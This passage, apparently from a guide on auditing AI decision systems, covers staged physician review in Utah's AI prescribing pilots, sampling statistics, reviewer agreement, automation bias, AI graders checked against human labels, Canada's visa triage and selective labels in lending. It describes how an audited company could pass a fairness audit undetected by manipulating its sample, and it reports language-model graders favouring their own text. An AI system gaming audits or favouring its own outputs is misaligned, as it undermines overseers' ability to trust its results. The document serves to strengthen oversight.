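ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the company's three-stage plan for reviewing the system's prescriptions. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system escalated. The first stage lasts at least four weeks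 and the second at least eight. To advance to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives much the same account, with a monthly sample of at least 10%. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third.

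The table uses the rule of three to estimate how high the error rate could plausibly be after an error-free run at each stage. It assumes one prescription per patient, a second stage that ends with the 500th patient, and a third stage with an invented volume of 1,000 prescriptions a month.

| Stage | Reviews without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| First: approval in advance | 100 | 3% |
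| Second: review of every case afterwards | 400 | 0.75% |
| First and second combined | 500 | 0.6% |
| Third: one month's 10% sample | 100 | 3% |
| Third: one week's share of that sample | 25 | 11% |

The evidence for any one month therefore becomes weaker in the third stage, when patients have the least protection. In the first stage, physicians can stop a bad prescription. In the second, the patient may already be using the cream when a physician notices the mistake. In the third, if ten of the 1,000 monthly prescriptions were wrong, the random sample would catch one of them on average. Missing the rest may be acceptable for mild acne, since the AI can prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, but a benefits agency should hesitate to use the same approach for refusals that leave people without rent money.

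The requirement for no serious adverse events is also weak. Even if none of 100 patients has one, the true rate could still be 3%, which would be extremely high for an acne cream.

Checking 100 cases against the 95% agreement target passes some systems that fall short of it and fails some that meet it. If physicians disagree with exactly 5% of a system's prescriptions in the long run, the system has about a 62% chance of passing, which requires no more than five disagreements in the 100 cases. A system with a true disagreement rate of 8% has an 18% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 10% has a 6% chance. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations before the pilot, but ASCO AI in Oncology does not report the number of cases, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error.

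The third stage also needs the weighting described above. Physicians review every case with a side effect or an escalation but only a tenth of the others, so pooling the results would exaggerate the error rate. For example, 50 of the 1,000 monthly prescriptions might involve a side effect or an escalation, and 10 of those might be wrong. Reviewers might also find 1 wrong prescription among 95 sampled from the other 950. Pooling would give 11 errors in 145 reviews, or 7.6%. Each sampled prescription represents ten, so the weighted estimate would be 20 errors in 1,000 prescriptions, or 2%.

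#### When to return to full review

Under the state's rules, the company must report a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event within 24 hours. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, this pauses automatic prescribing and puts the system back under full human review. Those triggers depend on someone noticing a dramatic event. A gradual decline in performance, a new model version, new drugs and a new group of patients should also be triggers. Review should also tighten if the company falls behind on its scheduled checks.

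To detect a gradual decline, the state would need a limit that chance rarely reaches. With 100 sampled cases a month, it could require full review after 10 or more disagreements. If the true disagreement rate stayed at 5%, chance would trigger a full review in about 3% of months. If the rate rose to 10%, a full review would be triggered in about 55% of months, so the state would probably notice the change within two or three months.

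The severity of a disagreement also matters. In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, and its doctors have disagreed with the system many times. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that the company rated all the disagreements from roughly the first three months as minor-to-moderate risk at most. It would make little sense for such a case to trigger the same response as a prescription that could put someone in hospital.

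#### What the earlier renewal pilots add

Doctronic's pilot shows how slowly physician review may be reduced. Seven months after the pilot began, physicians were still approving every renewal in advance. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They agreed with only 69% of its decisions not to renew, and considered the rest too cautious. Weighting the two agreement rates by 0.72 and 0.28 gives an overall rate of about 85%.

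When the first physician did not approve a recommended renewal and asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Because the second physician saw only cases the first had not approved, this check could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. To find out how often physicians approve renewals too readily, the company would have to send a second physician a random sample of the cases the first approved.

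The state later changed the conditions for moving Doctronic to its second phase. It originally required 250 prescriptions in total, but it now requires 250 for each group of medications, an approach called stratification. If only 10 of the first 250 renewals had been for antidepressants, a perfect record would have been compatible with an error rate of up to 26% for those drugs. With 250 per group, a perfect record is compatible with an error rate of at most 1.2% for each group.

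Another company, Legion Health, has a stricter target for its psychiatric renewals. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 renewals, which allows at most four disagreements. Physicians then review the next 1,000 after the fact, and finding no errors would put the error rate below 0.3%.

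### Who should draw the sample

All these calculations assume that the cases were chosen at random. If the organisation under review picks them, it can make its system look better than it is. For example, if 5% of refusals are wrong, a sample of 500 refusals would include about 25 wrong ones. A vendor could lower the error rate in the sample to 2% by replacing 15 of those with correct refusals. An auditor who compared the ages and incomes in the sample with those of all claimants would be unlikely to notice, because only 3% of the files would have changed.

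In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of manipulation for a measure of group fairness. In the simulation, a company holds all the data and gives an outside auditor a sample. The auditor compares two groups' rates of a given outcome using the same kind of ratio as the Barcelona audit, always dividing the lower rate by the higher. The company wants this ratio to reach the US threshold of 0.8. A supervisory authority with access to the full data can then test whether the sample is representative.

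The researchers trained a neural network on each of seven datasets, most of them from US census surveys, and tried several ways of building a misleading sample. One method uses only real records and changes their chances of selection just enough to reach the target ratio. Another swaps some records for similar real ones. Others alter people's characteristics or the recorded decisions.

The authority runs seven statistical tests to catch the company. Most of them measure how far the sample is from the full dataset, and the sample fails if it is further away than 95% of honest random samples of the same size. Some tests use only group membership and decisions, while others use everything known about each person. The company can keep drawing samples until one passes.

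These are the highest ratios that got past all seven tests:

| What the model predicts | True ratio | With a 10% sample | With a 20% sample |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Income, older census data | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Income, newer census data | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Moving home | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public insurance coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
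| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

On three of the seven datasets, the company could reach the threshold undetected even with the larger sample. Two had true ratios not far below 0.8, so small changes were enough. In the fraud data, only about 1% of cases are fraudulent, so moving a few of them changes the ratio a lot. The tests easily caught methods that altered people's characteristics, but selecting or swapping real records was much harder to detect.

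These experiments assume a company that knows which tests the authority will use and sets out to deceive it, so they show what such a company could do, not how often this happens. They also make the authority's job look harder than it is in one respect, because an authority with all the data could calculate the true ratio itself. The benefits agency could likewise calculate its refusal rates, but not its rates of wrong refusals. Its sample would also cover about 1% of decisions, and honest samples of that size vary more, which makes a manipulated sample harder to detect.

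Lafargue and colleagues recommend that auditors use larger samples, combine tests, avoid letting the company choose the sample freely, and keep the right to see the full data or request more. The last two are probably the most useful, since an auditor who draws the sample doesn't need to detect a manipulated one. Utah has at least part of what these two require. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla to give de-identified patient data to state-vetted outside auditors so that they can validate its statistics.

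At the benefits agency, the sample should be drawn by someone who reports to neither the vendor nor the caseworkers' managers, such as the internal audit team or a national audit office. The auditor first fixes the list of decisions, checking it against the post room's count of claims to make sure none are missing. The auditor should draw the sample after the decisions are final, because caseworkers may take more care with claims they know someone will check. If the auditor uses a random-number program and publishes its starting value, anyone with the list can repeat the draw and confirm the result. Nobody should know the starting value until the list is fixed.

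If the agency cannot find a sampled file, it should not substitute another, because the missing files may differ from the ones it can find. Suppose 40 of 500 sampled refusals have no usable record, and reviewers find that 23 of the other 460 were wrong. The error rate among the reviewed refusals is 5%, but the rate in the full sample could be anywhere from 4.6%, if none of the 40 were wrong, to 12.6%, if all of them were. The agency should report that range.

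## How reviewers and AI graders judge the sampled decisions

Once the agency draws its sample, someone has to decide whether each decision in it was right. The calculations so far assumed that reviewers always judge correctly. In practice they make mistakes and disagree with each other, and if they can see what the AI recommended, many will tend to agree with it and find too few errors.

### The steps of a review

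Reviewers first need a written standard of correctness. For the benefits agency, it would include the income limit of €1,500, the exclusion of one-off payments, the month whose income counts and which documents take priority when they conflict. It must also specify whether "wrong" means wrong on the evidence the agency had at the time or wrong in light of what emerged later. If a claimant is refused and later finds a missing payslip that proves they were entitled, the refusal was wrong only in the second sense, because no caseworker could have known. The agency should record the two kinds of error separately. Reviewers also need a third verdict, "cannot tell", because otherwise they will guess when a file contains too little evidence.

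Even reviewers with experience of benefits need a standard. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested nonprofit caseworkers who help clients with programmes such as SNAP (US food stamps). Without a chatbot's help, they answered only 49% of the questions correctly. Reviewers need to know the rules much better than that before anyone treats their verdicts as the correct answers.

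The reviewer then decides the claim from scratch, without seeing the AI output. For claim 048213, the reviewer receives the claim form, the payroll figure and the payslips, but not the score of 0.81, the stated reason, the caseworker's decision or the letter. If a batch contains only refusals, the reviewer knows the outcome anyway, so the agency should mix in approvals. The reviewer can open the rest of the record only after entering a verdict.

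A second reviewer judges the same claim without seeing the first verdict. This doubles the cost of review, so the agency may have to limit double review to part of the sample. That part should be chosen at random, because rechecking only the refusals that the first reviewer called wrong would have the same flaw as the second physician's check in Doctronic's pilot.

When two reviewers disagree, a senior adjudicator reads both sets of reasons and decides. The adjudicator should also note why the reviewers disagreed, since repeated disputes over the same point usually mean the standard is unclear.

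Finally, someone codes the cause and severity of each error. For claim 048213, the causes would be a payroll feed that counted a one-off payment and a caseworker who did not open the payslips. The severity would be ten weeks without the benefit. Counting wrong refusals by cause, not just in total, lets the agency work out whether to repair a data feed, retrain a model or give caseworkers more time.

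### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two reviewers judge the same 500 refusals. They both call the same 20 wrong and the same 460 right, and each calls 10 more wrong that the other calls right. They agree on 480 of the 500, or 96%.

This sounds better than it is, because most refusals are right and two people would often agree by luck. Each reviewer calls 6% of the refusals wrong. If they had picked those at random, both would say "wrong" in 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.4% of cases and "right" in 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.4%, so they would agree in about 88.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they actually filled:

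$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.960 - 0.887}{1 - 0.887} \approx 0.65$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A reviewer who marked every refusal as correct without opening a file would agree with a careful colleague 94% of the time, but kappa would be 0.

When one of these reviewers calls a refusal wrong, the other agrees only two times in three, even though a common rule of thumb treats a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" agreement. Kappa also depends on how common errors are. If each reviewer had called half of the refusals wrong and they still agreed on 96%, kappa would be 0.92. The agency should therefore publish the four counts along with kappa, and be wary of comparing kappa between offices whose error rates differ a lot.

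The 20 disputes also affect the estimated error rate, which is 4% if the adjudicator decides that none of those refusals was wrong and 8% if all were. If the adjudicator finds 5 of the 20 wrong, the total is 25 wrong refusals, or 5%. Across 20,000 refusals, an error rate of 4% would mean 800 people wrongly refused, and 8% would mean 1,600.

High agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts are correct, since two reviewers who misread a rule in the same way will agree. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bias in the Loop* that agreement may also overstate quality when reviewers have seen the same AI suggestion.

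### Whether people correct the AI's mistakes

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran to test whether human oversight prevents discrimination. It involved 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. About a third decided alone, another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that favoured men and Germans. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums for money or played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep it. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

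Professionals who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led professionals to discriminate against both women and Italians. They were equally likely to follow either model, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

Participants did not follow either model blindly. Even when the model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. This fairly weak influence on each choice was still enough to reverse the gender bias across all their choices. In interviews afterwards, participants asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

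Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that AI recommendations influenced people much more strongly. In 1,526 résumé-screening tasks, 528 people each picked three of five candidates to interview. The candidates were all men, and names and club memberships indicated their race. With no AI or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When simulated recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The researchers had matched the candidates' qualifications, so following the AI did not mean choosing a worse candidate. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people break ties than of what they do when a payslip contradicts the recommendation.

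Medical experiments come closer to that situation because the questions have right answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. They answered alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

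In 48 cases, a physician's initial answer was right and the assistant's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported the assistant's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so the experiment can't establish that the citations caused the change. Still, the result is a reason to worry about a screen that shows "income above limit" next to an official-looking payroll figure. Better explanations may not help much. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

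Other results are more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists' accuracy fell after AI help in only 32 observations (0.6%) and improved more often. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters reduced the gender bias in an AI's lists of recommended candidates but did not eliminate it. By contrast, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that experts reversed their judgment to match the AI in 67 of 560 assessments of tumour samples. The reversals were right in 29 assessments and wrong in 38 (about 7% of the 560). Time pressure did not make wrong reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

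The 0.6% and the 7% are hard to compare because a share of all assessments depends on both how often the AI was wrong and how readily people deferred to it. The figure that matters for oversight is the share of the AI's mistakes that people catch. In the dermatology experiment, physicians who were initially right kept their answer 65% of the time when given wrong advice.

The design of the review task also affects how many errors people catch. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, and participants sceptical of AI caught more errors. A review form that requires a cause and a severity code only for "wrong" verdicts creates the same temptation to tick "right". The agency could ask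 for a short reason with every verdict and leave the coding to the adjudicator.

Blind review avoids most of these problems. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, notes that people rely less on an AI's mistakes if they decide before they see its recommendation. But a caseworker who decided every claim from scratch would save little time by using AI, so agencies mostly keep blind decisions for the review sample. In daily work, staff see the recommendation, so the agency needs another way to find out whether they check it.

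### What a low override rate means

Many organisations count how often staff overrule the AI. Suppose the benefits model recommends 20,200 refusals in a year and caseworkers overrule 200 of them, leaving 20,000. The override rate is 1%, and at least two quite different situations could produce it:

| | Good model, attentive staff | Worse model, inattentive staff |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recommendations to refuse | 20,200 | 20,200 |
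| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 1,200 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff overrule | 200 | 200 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong refusals that remain | 0 | 1,000 |
| Expected overrides in 60 planted test cases | 60 | 10 |

The last row shows how to tell them apart. The agency prepares 60 files in which the claimant is clearly entitled but the screen recommends refusal, and mixes them into the ordinary queue over several months. Attentive staff will overrule nearly all of them, while staff who catch one mistake in six will overrule about ten. Chance is very unlikely to hide so large a difference. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags.

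The mistakes in the test cases must be about as hard to spot as the model's real ones. If they are too easy, staff will look more careful than they are. Test cases should also be rare, because people search harder once they expect to find something. Some should carry a correct recommendation, to detect staff who overrule at random to look diligent. The cases must be fictitious, so that no real claimant waits longer because of the test. Staff should know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests.

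If the planted mistakes are realistic, the share that reviewers catch can also be used to estimate roughly how many wrong recommendations the model makes. For example, if reviewers catch one in six planted mistakes and correctly override 200 of the model's recommendations, the model would have made about 1,200 wrong recommendations in total.

In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act for the German research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) argues that organisations should test human oversight itself and not rely on it if it fails to prevent harm. For the second agency in the table, that would mean fixing the model or reorganising the work. Telling caseworkers to pay more attention would probably not be enough.

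### Correcting an AI grader with human reviews

At half an hour per claim, people can check only a small share of the refusals. An AI grader, typically a language model with the written standard in its prompt, can check all 20,000. But it makes mistakes too, so the agency cannot report the grader's results as they are.

Suppose the grader marks 4% of the 20,000 refusals as wrong, or 800. People also review a random 500 of them, without seeing the grader's verdicts:

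| | People say wrong | People say right | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grader says wrong | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Grader says right | 9 | 473 | 482 |
| Total | 25 | 475 | 500 |

In these 500 cases, the grader marks 3.6% as wrong and people mark 5%, so the grader is 1.4 points too low. Adding that difference to its figure for all refusals gives the corrected estimate:

$$4\% + (5\% - 3.6\%) = 5.4\%$$

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in the journal *Science* in 2023. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that the estimate is unbiased for samples of any size, along with its variance. In terms of the example, the standard error is

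$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{d - b^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{20{,}000} + \frac{0.022 - 0.014^2}{500}} \approx 0.7 \text{ points}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the $N$ refusals that the grader marks wrong, $d$ is the share of the $n$ human-reviewed cases in which the grader and the human reviewers disagree (11 of 500), and $b$ is the gap between their error rates. The human reviews alone would give a standard error of 1.0 points. To reach 0.7 points without the grader, the agency would need more than 1,000 human reviews, so the grader saves over 250 hours of work.

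*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a different correction. It estimates how often the grader catches wrong refusals (here 16 out of 25) and how often it clears right ones (473 out of 475), then calculates the true error rate that would lead the grader to mark 4% as wrong. That rate is 5.6%, well within the margin of error of the first estimate.

The grader can also help find the people who were wrongly refused. In the sample, 16 of its 18 marks were correct. If that rate holds for all 800 refusals it marked, staff could check them in 400 hours and would find about 700 people the agency owes money. The grader would still miss roughly a third of the wrong refusals.

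#### When the gain disappears

The plain correction helps only if the grader disagrees with people in fewer cases than there are errors, which in the example means fewer than about 25 in 500. Suppose a more suspicious grader caught the same 16 wrong refusals but raised 20 false alarms. Counting the 9 errors it missed, it would disagree with people in 29 cases, and the standard error would rise to 1.1 points, which is worse than ignoring the grader. It would still agree with people on 94% of refusals, which a vendor might well advertise, although a useless grader that called every refusal right would agree on 95%.

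A refinement called power tuning gives the grader a weight between 0 and 1, based on how closely its verdicts track the human ones. For the suspicious grader, the best weight is about 0.4, which lowers the standard error to 0.8 points. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains that with enough data, power tuning never does worse than human reviews alone. However, it cites evidence that the correction can do worse than conventional statistics when there are very few human labels. The software it presents requires at least 15 human-labelled cases, which is far too few for rare errors. If 5% of refusals are wrong, a sample of 15 has a 46% chance of containing no wrong refusals, in which case it cannot be used to estimate how many the grader misses.

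The correction also assumes that the human verdicts are correct. If reviewers see the grader's marks first and defer to them, the two sets of verdicts will differ less and the corrected estimate will move towards the grader's original estimate. The 500 cases must be a random sample of the same refusals, or be weighted to represent them, and each new version of the grader needs a new set of human reviews.

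#### Biases that graders have shown

Small choices in a grader's prompt can shift its verdicts a great deal. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a model that read a few worked examples, then accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples were acceptances, its acceptance rate rose to 29.5 percentage points above the human consensus on one set of questions and 19.5 on another. An equally large majority of rejections had no such effect. The experiment covered a single pair of models, so other graders may behave differently. But if 95% of an agency's past decisions were right, filling the prompt with typical cases would risk the same leniency. The paper recommends balancing the examples and averaging over several sets of them, but adds that balancing does not make individual verdicts reliable.

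Graders can also favour text that resembles their own. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models screening résumés preferred those they had written, even when the quality was the same. The bias against human-written résumés ranged from 67% to 82% across major models. A model that grades its own refusal recommendations may also favour its own reasoning. Using a grader from another provider is a sensible precaution, although two models can miss the same errors. Human review of a random sample would reveal either problem.

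### Canada's checks on visa triage

Canada's immigration department compares an automated visa system with its own officers. *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, 2022) describes a system that sorts applications by complexity and automatically finds some straightforward applicants eligible. An officer then checks for security and criminality problems and makes the final decision. The system never refuses an application or recommends refusal. To check that the system is fair and works as intended, the department sends "a certain percentage" of the applications selected for automatic eligibility approval to full human review instead.

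The department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a similar tool, which handles work permits and uses only human-written rules. It describes the test as whether officers make the same positive findings as the tool. Those officers receive a spreadsheet with the triage result and are trained not to let it influence them. The visa system has a stronger safeguard. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports from the visa system's official impact assessment that officers do not learn the triage rules or receive the system's analysis. If that also holds for the redirected files, the check is close to a blind review.

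The check covers only positive findings. A benefits agency using the same check could find its 1,600 wrong approvals but none of its 1,000 wrong refusals. Kappa can't measure agreement here either, because the system's finding is positive in every file checked, and kappa is then 0 whatever the officers decide. The share of files in which officers disagreed with the system would be more useful. Agreement with officers also tests consistency more than correctness. *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that the department derives some rules from patterns in past decisions, so a tool could learn officers' old prejudices and pass the check because of them.

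The comparison can also miss harm unrelated to the finding itself. The Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023) examined a related tool for spouses and partners already in Canada. The department planned to verify that the tool decided as an officer would, but it did not monitor whether the tool shortened waiting times for everyone. Applications whose eligibility was approved automatically finished about two months sooner on average. The tool sent almost all Haitian applicants to manual processing, and they waited twice as long for a decision. The auditors acknowledge that some of those cases may have been more complex, but the department had not examined how much of the longer wait this explained.

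Applicants can see very little of this. Das and colleagues compared the visa system's impact assessment with 3,227 posts from Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. In the posts about temporary visas, applicants swapped stories to work out how much money in the bank would be enough, or why others had heard back sooner. Those posts made up only about 5% of the collection, and people who post on Reddit are not typical applicants. The study therefore can't establish how common such confusion is, but it does show what people resort to when a refusal letter gives only generic grounds.

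Yameena Ansari, one of the lawyers interviewed in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, says that the records available to applicants contain no simple note of whether automated triage played a role, and that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the system classified them. The department replies that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration, and it points to its published impact assessments. It keeps the triage rules secret to prevent fraud, which is a reasonable concern, but a note that a tool had sorted the file would not reveal the rules.

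## Measuring accuracy when the true outcome is unseen or changed by the decision

Reviewers at the benefits agency can work out whether a claimant was entitled, because entitlement depends on facts that already existed on the day of the decision. A lender can't check its decisions this way, because whether a loan was a good idea depends on whether the borrower goes on to repay it. Lenders, hospitals and employers therefore have to compare their predictions with what happens later. That comparison can fail because the outcome is known too late, because the organisation sees it only for people it approved, or because the decision itself changed it.

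### Outcomes that arrive late

Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a month, each due after 12 months, and installs a new model in January. By the time it knows how January's loans turned out, it has made 12,000 loans with that model.

A simple default rate is misleading when many loans are recent, because those loans have had little time to go wrong. If a lender divides all defaults so far by all loans so far, the rate will look best when lending is growing fastest. The lender should instead compare loans at the same age. For example, it could compare the share of this January's borrowers who miss a payment within three months with the same figure for last January's borrowers. A missed payment is only a rough guide to default, so the lender also needs to check how often missed payments led to default on older loans.

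Even short loans can take a while to settle. Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022), in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, studied a lender in Nigeria whose loans typically fell due after 28 days. About three months after applying, people still owed 46% of the credit they had received, presumably because many had since taken out further loans.

### Selective labels

Waiting doesn't help if the outcome never appears. A lender that refuses an applicant will never learn whether that person would have repaid. Researchers call this problem selective labels. The true outcome is visible only for people who received one of the possible decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions, where nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

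D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while advising a company that made very small loans, where human loan officers had made the past decisions. When the AI system would have refused a loan that an officer approved, the repayment data showed which of them was right. When the AI would have approved a loan that an officer refused, there was no repayment data. The lender can see the money it loses on bad loans, but it can't see when it wrongly refuses a loan, a mistake that mostly harms the applicant. A lender that looks only at its own data will therefore find many reasons to become stricter and few to approve more loans.

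A related distortion, verification bias, arises when a test result affects who gets a definitive check. Suppose an AI system reads scans from 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a disease. It flags 80 of those 100, along with 90 healthy patients. Doctors order a definitive test for everyone it flagged, but for only a random tenth of the 830 it didn't flag. They will find about 2 of the 20 cases the system missed, and might conclude that it caught 80 of 82, or 98%, when it caught 80%. Counting each patient in that random tenth as ten corrects the figure. If the doctors had tested only flagged patients, the system would appear to catch every case.

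#### What a lender can work out without new loans

Suppose a lender refuses 20,000 applicants a year. Its records can't show how many of them would have repaid, so the number could be anything from none to all of them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two assumptions that together would allow an exact estimate. The first is that, among applicants with the same recorded data, those the lender refused are as likely to repay as those it approved. This fails if loan officers act on information that isn't recorded. The second is that every kind of applicant has some chance of approval, which fails if the lender refuses everyone below a fixed score.

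The lender could instead train a second model to predict the missing repayments, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes. But that model would learn from approved applicants, and the lender refused the others because it thought they were different.

Without such assumptions, the lender can still calculate a range. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues showing that, when the lender compares a new AI system with its current decisions, the uncertainty comes only from people whom the current process refused and the AI would approve. If the AI would approve 3,000 of the 20,000 refused applicants, the lender can ignore the other 17,000. The range becomes narrower still if the lender has run a randomised trial of two approval processes, because it then sees outcomes for some people whom one process approved and the other would have refused.

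#### Lending to a random few

A more direct solution is to approve some refused applicants at random. If the lender lends to 200 of the 20,000 and 150 repay, it can estimate that about 75% of all 20,000 would have repaid. The 95% interval is roughly 69% to 81%, or 13,800 to 16,200 people.

That doesn't mean that the lender was wrong about 15,000 people. Suppose it earns €150 on a loan that is repaid and loses €600 on one that isn't. It then breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay, so lending to the whole group would lose money. The average may hide a better group, though. Suppose half of the refused applicants, and half of the 200, were just below the cut-off score:

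| Refused applicants | Loans | Repaid | 95% interval for repayment | Lender's gain or loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Just below the cut-off | 100 | 90 | 84–96% | +€7,500 |
| Further below | 100 | 60 | 50–70% | −€15,000 |
| All | 200 | 150 | 69–81% | −€7,500 |

The experiment costs €7,500 and suggests that the lender is turning away about 10,000 profitable customers a year, each worth an average of €75. A lender with a small budget could focus its exceptions on the applicants it is least sure about, as long as it records each applicant's chance of selection. *Hidden Tails* (2026) similarly proposes estimating the risk of extreme losses by ranking possible observations by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to its cost.

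At least two lenders have run such experiments. Karlan and Zinman (2007), in *Expanding Credit Access*, worked with a South African lender that charged about 200% annual interest. Loan officers classed 787 of the new applicants they rejected as marginal and the other 705 as clearly unsuitable. A computer then randomly selected 325 of the marginal applicants for the officers to approve, with better odds for those with better credit scores. The officers complied only 53% of the time and made 172 loans. Borrowers repaid 71.5% of these in full, compared with 76.4% of the 1,405 loans the officers had approved in the normal way. The extra loans seem to have been profitable, though less so than the normal ones.

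The lender had evidently rejected many people who were nearly as reliable as its customers. But 71.5% is probably too high for rejected applicants in general, because the experiment excluded the 705 and officers could pick the best of the 325. Even among the 325, the true rate could be anywhere from 38% to 85%, depending on how many of the people the officers still refused would have repaid. A lender that wants a reliable estimate has to stop its staff from overruling the random choice.

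The Nigerian lender came closer to that. It automatically approved half of the 46,937 applicants in its trial, whatever their credit score, unless the application raised a fraud warning. It limited the possible damage by starting with loans of about $3 to $35.

#### Who pays for random exceptions

In the worked example, 50 people end up with a debt they didn't repay and probably a worse credit record. The evidence on how such loans affect borrowers is fairly reassuring. Björkegren and colleagues found that automatic approval improved applicants' subjective well-being after about three months, and they ruled out large effects on income or spending in either direction. In South Africa, 6 to 12 months after applying, people the computer had selected were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job and less likely to report hunger, although their mental health seemed slightly worse. But these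 loans were small, so we can't infer much from them about what would happen to someone who received a mortgage they couldn't afford.

The lender could protect these borrowers by promising not to pursue unpaid debts. But if they knew about the promise, they might repay less often than ordinary borrowers, and the estimate would be too low.

Random exceptions also mean that two people with identical files can get different answers. But every refused applicant can have the same chance of an exception, and the 19,800 who don't get a loan are no worse off than without the experiment. Leaving the exceptions to loan officers would arguably be less fair. Keeping the random approvals secret is harder to defend. Karlan and Zinman report that nobody told the South African applicants that chance had played a part in the decisions on their applications. A lender could at least state in its terms that it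 approves a small share of applications at random.

Some exceptions would be unacceptable however useful the data. An immigration department should not admit a random selection of people who failed a security check, and a hospital should not give a drug to patients with a known allergy to it. Randomly refusing people something they are entitled to is also wrong. At the benefits agency, random approvals would also be pointless, because paying 200 refused claimants would not show whether they were entitled to the money.

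An organisation can sometimes gather evidence about rejected cases without reversing its decisions. For example, an employer could interview a random sample of rejected applicants, although an interview is weaker evidence than a year's work. When nobody can observe whether a patient would have recovered under a different treatment decision, evaluators may have to use experts' guesses in place of the outcome, as in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026).

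### Outcomes that the decision changes

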